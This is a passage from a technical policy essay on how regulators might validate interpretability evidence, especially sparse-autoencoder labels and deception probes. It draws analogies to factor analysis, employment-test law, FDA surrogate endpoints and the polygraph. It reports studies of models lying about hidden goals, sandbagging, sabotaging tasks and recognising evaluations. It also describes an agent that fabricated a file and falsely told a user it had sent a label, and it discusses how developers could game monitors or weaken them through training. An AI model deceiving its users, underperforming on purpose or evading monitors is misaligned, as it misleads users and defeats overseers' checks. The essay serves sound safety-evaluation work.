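Thurstone responded by preferring *simple structure*, a rotation in which each test depends on few factors. In 1958 Henry Kaiser expressed a version of this preference as a formula called varimax, which is used to find the rotation that makes the squared loadings vary most. In the example, this rotation gives the verbal and spatial factors. Simplicity is a reason to prefer a description, but it doesn't prove that the brain works that way. Later psychologists stated in advance which loadings should be zero, so that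 data could contradict these predictions. Many also adopted hierarchies with a general ability like Spearman's at the top and narrower abilities like Thurstone's beneath it.

SAEs have a similar structure. The decoder directions correspond to the loadings and the latent activations to the factor scores, and inserting a table and its inverse between them does not change the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is used to choose among solutions with the same reconstruction, as simple structure is in factor analysis. It also has the same weakness, since in the coloured-shapes example it favoured nine combinations over six simpler units only because the combinations had a lower penalty.

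The comparison with mental testing fails in two respects. First, sparsity rules out far more alternatives for an SAE than simple structure does for a set of mental tests, because most rotations would turn a few active latents into thousands, some of them negative. Under the strict conditions of the theorem by Song and colleagues, only one dictionary remains. Second, interpretability researchers can test the causal part of Borsboom's definition directly with activation patching and steering, whereas psychologists cannot intervene on a person's mind in this way.

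### How employment law avoided the question

American employers used intelligence tests throughout this dispute, and courts had to decide whether this was legal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required either a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without deciding what intelligence is.

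Four federal agencies built on this ruling in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. If a hiring test disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex or ethnic group, the employer has to validate it for the job. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes the three kinds of evidence that the Guidelines accept:

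| Kind of validity | What the data must show | Possible equivalent for a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important work behaviour | Readings predict deception in real use |
| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | The test prompts resemble real tasks |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | The probe responds to deception, and deception matters for the harm |

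None of these requires an employer to say whether ability is one thing or seven. Under the Guidelines, a test's name or descriptive label is also not evidence of validity, and an employer using a test meant to measure a trait such as intelligence or leadership cannot rely mainly on content evidence. A latent supported only by the label "deception" and a page of convincing examples would fail on both grounds.

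The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June 2026 that their validation rules are unlawful because they require more than the civil rights statute does and push employers towards decisions based on race. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that the opinion does not itself change any statute or regulation, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that its proposal has gone to the White House for review.

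A second complaint applies to measurements of AI models, though the constitutional objection has no obvious bearing on them. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argued that a typical employer could not make sense of them. A standard for internal evidence would do better to require a few studies that could prove a label wrong.

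### Random baselines

A language model usually writes a latent's label, which is a short description based on passages that activate the latent. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. A high score on these predictions seems to be good evidence for the label.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this success depends on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. One had a fixed random decoder. Another had a random encoder, so the patterns each latent responded to were random. The third had a near-random decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

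On the description test, where guessing scores 0.5, normal SAEs scored 0.90 and the near-random version scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a single latent could detect a known concept, such as the language of a text. At one sparsity setting, the normal SAE and the version with a random decoder both scored 0.70, and the version with a random encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a common concept by luck.

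In a third test, the researchers replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model's output then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language of Parisians. Normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and the near-random version reached 0.78. So even a successful intervention, which looks like the causal evidence that Borsboom wanted, does not show that an SAE has found the model's own units.

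However, "near-random" is a generous description of the third version. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because

$$0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.$$

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions rarely score above 0.1, so these latents could learn a great deal. The fully random versions are a cleaner comparison, and normal SAEs clearly beat them on two tests. The random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, and on reconstruction it explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

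They also tested four types of SAE on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

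This test is harder than real conditions in one way, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs on Gemma used at most one latent for every seven. It is easier in another way, because the artificial features occurred independently. The bias towards common features is a problem for anyone looking for a rare one, such as a hidden objective.

Another control is to use a model with random weights instead of a trained one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models and found that the latents had description scores similar to those from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same thing in their random copy of GPT-2. This can happen because text is full of patterns and even an untrained model produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find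 a latent for "Tuesday" in a model that has learned nothing. A description score can therefore show that a latent responds to a recognisable kind of text, but not that the model has learned the concept or uses it.

### Latents that miss cases

The usual description test starts from passages that activate a latent, so it gives little information about relevant passages that do not. To measure this gap, Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, without any label, and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

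One study examined an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. To check that the passages were fair tests, people rated 62 that had failed to activate a latent. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

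Most latents did well, but an inspector cannot tell from a good label which ones will do badly. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A drafter who requires a larger dictionary to make an inspection more complete will get latents that miss more of what their labels cover.

Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and stayed active on shortened passages. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries, including the rare ones that matter most for an absence claim.

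Testing a latent on more messages helps when its misses are independent. A latent that responds to a fifth of deceptive messages would then miss ten in a row only 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. But some latents miss the same kind of case every time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), using spelling because anyone can check the right answer. A latent that was active on words beginning with S was inactive on "short", which had its own latent.

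The sparsity penalty explains this *absorption*. The word "short" has two features, beginning with S and being that particular word. If the latent for "short" covers both, the penalty is lower than if two latents were active, as with "blue square". Here the general latent for words beginning with S remains, but it doesn't activate on "short".

A general deception latent could have such a hole wherever a kind of deception is common enough to have its own latent. If a model often lies about having run software tests, the general latent might be active for every lie except those. An inspector would need to look for the specific latents too, and test the whole group on labelled examples of each kind of lie.

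### Latents with more than one meaning

The opposite failure is a latent that responds to more than its label covers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent that is active for both Socrates and Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a test on randomly chosen text would probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" would then score perfectly, because it would correctly predict that the latent was inactive on every passage.

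That paper, revised in October 2026, uses a stricter test. A language model is given the label and three passages, one that activates the latent weakly, one moderately and one strongly, and has to rank them by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would be right one time in six. The latents that contributed most to the total activation scored 61.8% on average, and the others 64.1%. The gap was statistically significant in five of the seven types of SAE, but it is small and doesn't show that most of the important latents are mislabelled.

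For a rule with a threshold, the more useful result is about how strongly a latent responds. The researchers made 80 artificial latents and, for each one, wrote a false explanation that swapped strong and moderate activation. The ordering test ranked the true explanation above the false one in all 80 cases. Tests that checked only whether a latent was active did so in at most 22. A laboratory that used one of those tests could approve a label without knowing whether a higher reading meant more of the property.

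Two labels can also describe one direction. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, so an inspector would list them as two features. But their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. The researchers call this *sharding*. The passages that activate a latent show when the SAE uses it, and steering shows how its direction affects the model. A label based on one may be wrong about the other.

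### Sparse autoencoders compared with plain probes

If the property is known in advance, an inspector may not need an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones built directly on activations, using 113 datasets and difficult conditions such as few examples or some wrong labels. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets. But when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary methods and picked the best method for each dataset, the results did not consistently improve.

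Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a test closer to what a regulator might want. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built on a few SAE latents did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE on chat data closed only part of the gap, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

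*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than any of the internal methods at making a model write about it. The best method for detecting a concept was to subtract the average activation without it from the average activation with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

People who find SAEs useful reply that these tests are irrelevant. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody has already thought of. In related work, Movva and colleagues used SAEs to suggest what makes people click on a headline and how Republican and Democratic speeches differ. They tested each suggestion on separate data and found about twice as many statistically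 significant patterns as other methods did. Investigators in Anthropic's auditing game also got hints from SAE latents about an objective they did not know to look for.

Both sides can be right, and a regulator can use both results. A wrong label does little harm in discovery, because the next step is to test the idea another way, but it does far more harm in a certificate, because no further test follows. An inspector could therefore use an SAE to decide what to investigate and a probe to make the measurement the rule specifies.

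Probes need controls as well. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success is due more to its capacity to memorise than to the model. A deception probe also needs to be tested on honest fiction, honest mistakes and truthful answers to hostile questions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it has learned to detect deception or one of these.

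### Holding behavioural tests to the same standard

A benchmark with "reasoning" or "safety" in its name may not measure that property, just as a latent labeled "deception" may not track deception. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many lacked a clear or agreed definition of what they were supposed to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. It would be inconsistent to reject internal evidence because its construct validity is weak, but accept benchmark scores without checking theirs.

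Discriminant evidence is a particular weakness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a general capability score for many models. This score was the main factor in a table of test results, much like Spearman's general ability. Several safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with it, so a developer could improve its "safety" score just by training a larger model.

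*MASK* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tries to separate honesty from knowledge. A model answers a neutrally worded question, then responds under pressure to say something else, and the response counts as a lie only if it contradicts the neutral answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which is the kind of separation Campbell and Fiske looked for.

MASK still relies on the assumption that the neutral answer reflects what the model believes, and a model that lied both times would pass. An internal probe does not need that assumption, so it makes sense to combine the two kinds of evidence, as Nanda advises. A regulator could run both on the same conversations. If the results disagreed, someone would have to read those conversations before either number went into a certificate.

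## Setting a pass mark that predicts harm and resists gaming

Suppose a deception probe has passed every check so far. Laboratories agree on its readings, and it responds to lies but not to fiction. A standards body still has to choose the score a model must stay below. If it chooses 0.5, someone should be able to show that models scoring above 0.5 do more harm than models scoring below it. Drug regulators often face a similar problem when they have to judge a treatment by a measurement long before they can see what happens to patients.

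### Surrogate endpoints

A drug trial would ideally measure *clinical outcomes*, meaning whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Strokes and deaths can take years to accumulate, so some trials measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, accepts blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, it based 45% of its new drug approvals on a surrogate. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three levels of evidence, and the last column here suggests what each would mean for a deception probe.

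| Level | Evidence for a medical surrogate | Possible equivalent for a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | It separates staged lies from honest answers |
| Reasonably likely | A strong rationale from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data | Its readings also track deception in real use, and researchers can explain why |
| Validated | A clear mechanism, and clinical data showing that changing the surrogate predicts a specific benefit | Several ways of lowering the reading also lower the harm, measured separately |

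Today's deception probes are candidates. For a surrogate at the second level, the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease, and data collected after the drug goes on sale show whether the surrogate predicted the benefit. A regulator could similarly set a provisional pass mark and collect incident reports to see whether models with higher probe readings cause more incidents. But accelerated approval exists because some patients cannot wait for a better trial, and a regulator would need a comparably urgent reason to let developers skip behavioural tests in return for a low reading.

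The best-known failure of a surrogate occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. Researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the extra beats subsided in 1,727 of them. Only these patients, whose surrogate had improved on treatment, entered the main comparison, in which a random half continued on a drug and the others took a placebo.

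According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors had little warning of the extra deaths.

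Extra heartbeats did predict death, so how did suppressing them make things worse? The biostatistician DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, explains that a good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. It must also capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. In symbols,

$$\Delta H = b\,\Delta S + g,$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in harm, $\Delta S$ is the change in the surrogate, $b$ is the effect of the surrogate on harm, and $g$ is everything the treatment does by other routes. In CAST, the surrogate moved in the right direction and the harm still rose, so $g$ must have outweighed any benefit. Observing untreated patients would never have revealed $g$.

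A table showing that models with high probe readings deceive people more often would have the same gap, because it would not show what happens when a developer retrains a model to lower its reading. To find out, researchers would have to give several models the kinds of safety training that developers use, and measure both the reading and the harmful behaviour before and after. If the reading falls but the behaviour does not, developers could meet a pass mark without making their models less harmful.

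### A stated context of use

The FDA qualifies a *biomarker*, a measured sign of some process in the body, only for a specific *context of use*, which the applicant has to name. FDA's *Context of Use* defines the term as a concise description of the biomarker's category and its intended role in developing drugs. One of its examples is a safety marker for sudden kidney damage from drugs in male rats. Qualification on those terms would not cover female rats or people. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) likewise notes that qualification for one context does not imply acceptance for any other.

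Messick made the same point about test scores. How much evidence a deception probe needs also depends on how it is used. A probe that selects transcripts for a person to read only has to find more deception than random selection would. If a low reading lets a model go on sale without further testing, the regulator needs to know how often the probe misses the kind of deception that matters.

Qualifying a biomarker with the FDA is slow. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* reports that only five of the 61 projects the FDA had accepted by July 2025 were for surrogate endpoints. For the four with available data, applicants took a median of nearly four years just to develop a qualification plan. Any particular probe file would be obsolete by then, so a similar scheme for AI would have to qualify the recipe for building probes.

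### The polygraph

Governments have already tried to regulate with an internal sign of deception. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with particular attention to the US Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to look for spies among its laboratory staff.

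The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In these, the polygraph told lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The council refused to extend this finding to screening. An examiner investigating a crime can ask whether someone took a particular file home on a particular day, but screening has no known event to ask about, so the questions are vague and both sides may be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. Anxiety also affects the signals the polygraph measures, even in honest people. The council thought even the figures for specific incidents were almost certainly too high, because laboratory tests were more uniform than real ones and field studies often had no independent record of the truth.

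Deception probes can similarly be used to investigate an incident, such as whether a model lied about a test result in its own log, or to screen for any hidden objective.

To illustrate screening, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the same kind of score as AUC, and the council expected real polygraphs to score below 0.90.

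| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal people under suspicion, or about 260 for each extra spy. Whether that is worth it is a policy question, on which an examiner has no special expertise. A standard for a deception probe should therefore specify the acceptable number of false alarms for each true one, and not leave the threshold to the laboratory.

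The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees, and that if they used it at all, a bad result should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test well when they have a more accurate test for people who screen positive, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. The council also worried that people with a strong motive could learn to beat the test, and that agencies with too much faith in it would relax their other security measures.

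US law restricts use of the polygraph but does not ban it. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from screening applicants or staff with lie detectors. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask a suspected employee to take a polygraph test but cannot dismiss that person over the result without additional evidence. Government employers are exempt. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its programme in light of the 2003 report, but whether to continue the screening at all was still an open issue in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials.

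The 1988 Act's treatment of theft investigations would suit deception probes quite well. An alarm from a probe could open an inquiry, but a regulator would need other evidence before penalising anyone.

### The accuracy of deception probes

The most cited figures for a deception probe come from the 2025 experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

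To train this kind of probe, researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as its answer in both cases. They train the probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe cannot learn whether the statement is true.

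*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes four of the test sets. In one, the model plays a role in a short scenario that gives it an opportunity to lie. In two others, it acts as a trader who has used inside information, and either reports on the trade or has to confirm that it used none. In the fourth, the model has instructions to underperform on certain tasks. None of these involves a model that lies because of an objective it acquired in training.

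Yoo and Skapars used the same four scenarios with a smaller Llama model and had GPT-4o label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. They then dropped the 766 of 1,995 responses (38%) labeled ambiguous. This is reasonable for studying probes, but it removes many of the cases that would cause trouble in an inspection. A probe trained on the role-play responses scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the two trading sets and 0.606 on underperformance. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored between 0.869 and 0.950 across these three sets, so the activations did contain the information, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that did not carry over.

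The headline detection rate also depended on how the threshold was set. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the original probe and found that the released code didn't set the threshold the way the original paper described. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of first averaging them over each response. After they corrected this, the detection rate at 1% false positives on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

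Results on other kinds of deception vary even more. In *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, a probe with the original instructions averaged 0.689 across ten test sets on a Gemma model, and scored 0.374 on one set, worse than guessing. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. It told an airline executive the truth about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. A reference procedure would therefore have to specify the exact wording of the instructions.

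Some probes may detect an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on inserted answers that asserted nothing and so could not be lies, yet the probes' outputs still depended on whether the model had been told to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector with an overall AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 was almost perfect when an instruction had prompted the deception, but could barely detect deception that arose without one. Regulators care most about the second kind, since a developer can find an instruction to lie by reading the prompt.

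Cooney and colleagues made a harder test by training models to lie about hidden beliefs. One model believed that the user was female and chose French word endings to match, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where 0.5 is chance. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. The median for a new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the examples. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors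 could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they might help in a wider audit.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on that kind of test. They trained larger probes, which combine many layers and tokens, on 163,016 transcripts. In their most impressive experiment, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. Their transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%. This is good evidence that internal readings can separate two models whose behavioural records look alike.

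The probes also detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than monitors that read only the agents' actions, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 on one benchmark. But Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask the agent a follow-up question before each reading. On a second benchmark with long tasks, they asked specifically about a hidden side task because less specific questions caused false alarms. An inspector who doesn't know what the agent might be hiding cannot tailor the question this way. Like other lie detectors, the probes also miss misleading statements that are literally true. Researchers had also planted the goals, as in the auditing game.

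### How many alarms are true

A rule needs the detection rate at a specified false positive rate, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that this detection rate will be high. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and trained probes on the activations of a second model as it read the transcripts. One result was an AUROC of 0.979, but the detection rate was 56.8% at 2% false positives and 18.9% at 1%.

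The value of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. If $r$ is the share of answers that are deceptive, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}.$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Among a million answers, it catches 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are true. The table shows the same calculation for other published results.

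| Result | Deception caught | False positives | True alarms, if 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, lowest reported figure | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Role-play set, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73% | 1% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, looser threshold | 57% | 2% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, stricter threshold | 19% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-goal denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues | 94% | 3% | 3% |

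In a test set where half the answers are deceptive, 99% of the first probe's alarms would be true. The probe is the same in both cases, so a developer can quote the laboratory figure accurately, but it will mislead a regulator who expects it to hold in ordinary use.

If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms, and those answers have to resemble real use. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds using ordinary answers to simple instructions. A model may set off many more false alarms when it plays a spokesperson or writes a thriller.

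A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If a second detector with the same accuracy checks every alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 90% of the answers that both flag are deceptive. Two probes trained on similar examples are unlikely to be that independent, since both might flag every truthful spokesperson. For agents, comparing the agent's report with its log is often a better follow-up. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The log shows that this report was false. Probes for agents therefore have the accurate follow-up test that the polygraph lacked, provided the developer keeps the logs.

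### What zero alarms can prove

Developers will usually want to report that a probe found nothing. If the probe catches a share $d$ of deceptive answers, and none of $n$ independent answers produces a true alarm, the developer can be 95% confident that the share of deceptive answers is below about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

This is the earlier bound for clean behavioural tests, divided by the detection rate. For 3,000 answers it gives the following limits.

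| Detection rate for the real target | Deceptive answers could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 950 |
| 57% | 1 in 570 |
| 19% | 1 in 190 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0% | Any rate at all |

The same clean record can therefore be strong evidence or none, and nothing in the record shows which.

A record with no alarms should also make a regulator suspicious. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1% should flag about 30 of 3,000 honest answers, and the chance that it flags none is less than one in a trillion. If a developer reports no alarms, reviewers may have dismissed the alarms that occurred, the laboratory may have raised the threshold, or the probe may not work on this kind of text. Each of these affects the detection rate. For example, if the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and reviewers recognise 80% of those, together they detect 76%.

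The bound also assumes that each answer gives the probe a fresh chance. That may be reasonable for occasional lies of different kinds, but not for a hidden objective, because a probe that cannot detect one model's way of lying will miss it every time. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a 20% chance that the probe is blind to objectives of that kind. Then even an unlimited number of clean answers only reduces the probability of a hidden objective to

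$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If the chance of blindness is 50%, the probability stays above 5%, which Cooney and colleagues give as an example of the limit a safety argument might need to meet. The whole argument here therefore depends on the chance of blindness, which nobody has measured.

Measuring it would take many different models, not many answers from one. Cooney and colleagues had 13 trained models. Had a probe caught all 13, they could have been 95% confident only that it catches at least 79% of such models. Reaching 95% would take 59 models without a miss. Even then, the figure would apply only to models like those in the test. Cooney and colleagues list three reasons why real cases could be harder:

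- Researchers can only build test cases in which they can confirm that the model is lying, and such lies may be easier to detect than others.
- A model that recognises the evaluation could lie in an obvious way there and more subtly elsewhere.
- Researchers have far less computing power and data than the companies that train commercial models, so they may never produce the hardest cases.

### When a measure becomes a target

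All these figures come from probes that nobody had much reason to beat. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, an idea now known as *Goodhart's law*. A probe reading is only loosely connected to actual deception, so once a sale depends on the reading, companies have a reason to look for ways to lower it without reducing deception.

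They can do so without any deliberate cheating. Suppose that a model which ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing on any one run because the test is noisy. If the developer may run the test ten times, independently, and file the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 65%:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The regulator can prevent this by having developers register each test before they run it and report every result.

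Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of deliberate gaming. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the company had installed software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official procedure was precise and repeatable, which made it easy to detect. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

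Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If a regulator finds that a model behaves differently in use than in tests, it may be that nobody planned the difference. A rule that punished only deliberate manipulation would not cover these cases.

Measures of explanation quality can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines two common scores for explanations that pick out the words behind a model's answer. One score measures how much the prediction changes when those words are removed, and the other measures how well the prediction holds up when only those words remain. The researchers raised both scores dramatically without changing the model's predictions or explanations on normal text. They could do this because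 the scores depend on how the model handles text with words missing, which is rare in actual use. A developer required to reach a minimum score could do so without explaining anything better.

Training can also weaken the monitors that read a model's activations, whether or not the developer intends it.

### Protecting the measure

One remedy is a *held-out measure*, a second probe that the regulator builds from different examples and keeps secret. The developer tests its model with the public probe, and the regulator then tests it with the secret one. If the public reading has improved from one version to the next and the secret reading has not, the developer may have improved the score without improving the model. But the two probes may share the same weaknesses, so gaming one could improve both readings. The developer also learns something about the secret probe from each result, so the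 regulator has to replace it from time to time. Secrecy creates a legal problem too, because a developer that fails has a fair claim to see the evidence against it. The regulator could disclose the probe in a dispute and then retire it.

*Unannounced tests* are like testing a car on the road. An inspector could take readings on a random sample of real conversations, or send test prompts through ordinary customer accounts and have the developer save the activations. The developer then has no scheduled test to prepare for. A model may still recognise an artificial prompt, so real conversations are better evidence, but they contain private information and usually nobody knows which answers were deceptive. An unannounced test can therefore show that readings in use differ from those in the laboratory, but people have to investigate to find out why.

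A regulator could also ban developers from training a model against the measure. This would keep the reading more independent of training, but it is hard to enforce. Ordinary training to make a model more honest should also lower the reading, so a lower reading alone would not show that a developer had broken the ban. Inspectors would need the training records to see whether the developer had used the probe's scores, or scores from a close copy. Developers can also break such a rule by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents in which companies unintentionally put training pressure on their models' written reasoning, which many monitors rely on. The ban would also need to cover using the readings to choose between finished versions of a model, since that too favours versions that score well for the wrong reasons.

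If the probe works, a ban would stop developers from using a helpful signal in training. They could instead train with one probe and reserve another for the official reading. This works only to the extent that the two probes are independent, and someone would have to test that after training, using models known to deceive.

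## Writing the requirement

A rule about a model's internals can take five forms. From least to most demanding, it can require the developer to disclose any internal analysis it has done, give independent verifiers access to the weights and activations, follow a reference procedure and report the result, reach a performance level by any validated method, or keep a named feature below a threshold.

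| Requirement | Who could check it | Evidence it needs | Does the evidence exist in late 2026? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose internal analysis | The regulator, from the developer's records | The developer's own results | Yes, at some developers | Law |
| Give verifiers access | The verifiers themselves | Logs of what they could run, and for how long | Yes, but few verifiers get such access | Law, with technical details in a standard |
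| Follow a reference procedure | Any laboratory with the files | Trials in which several laboratories measure the same models | No, though many of the parts exist | A standard, which a law can tell developers to follow |
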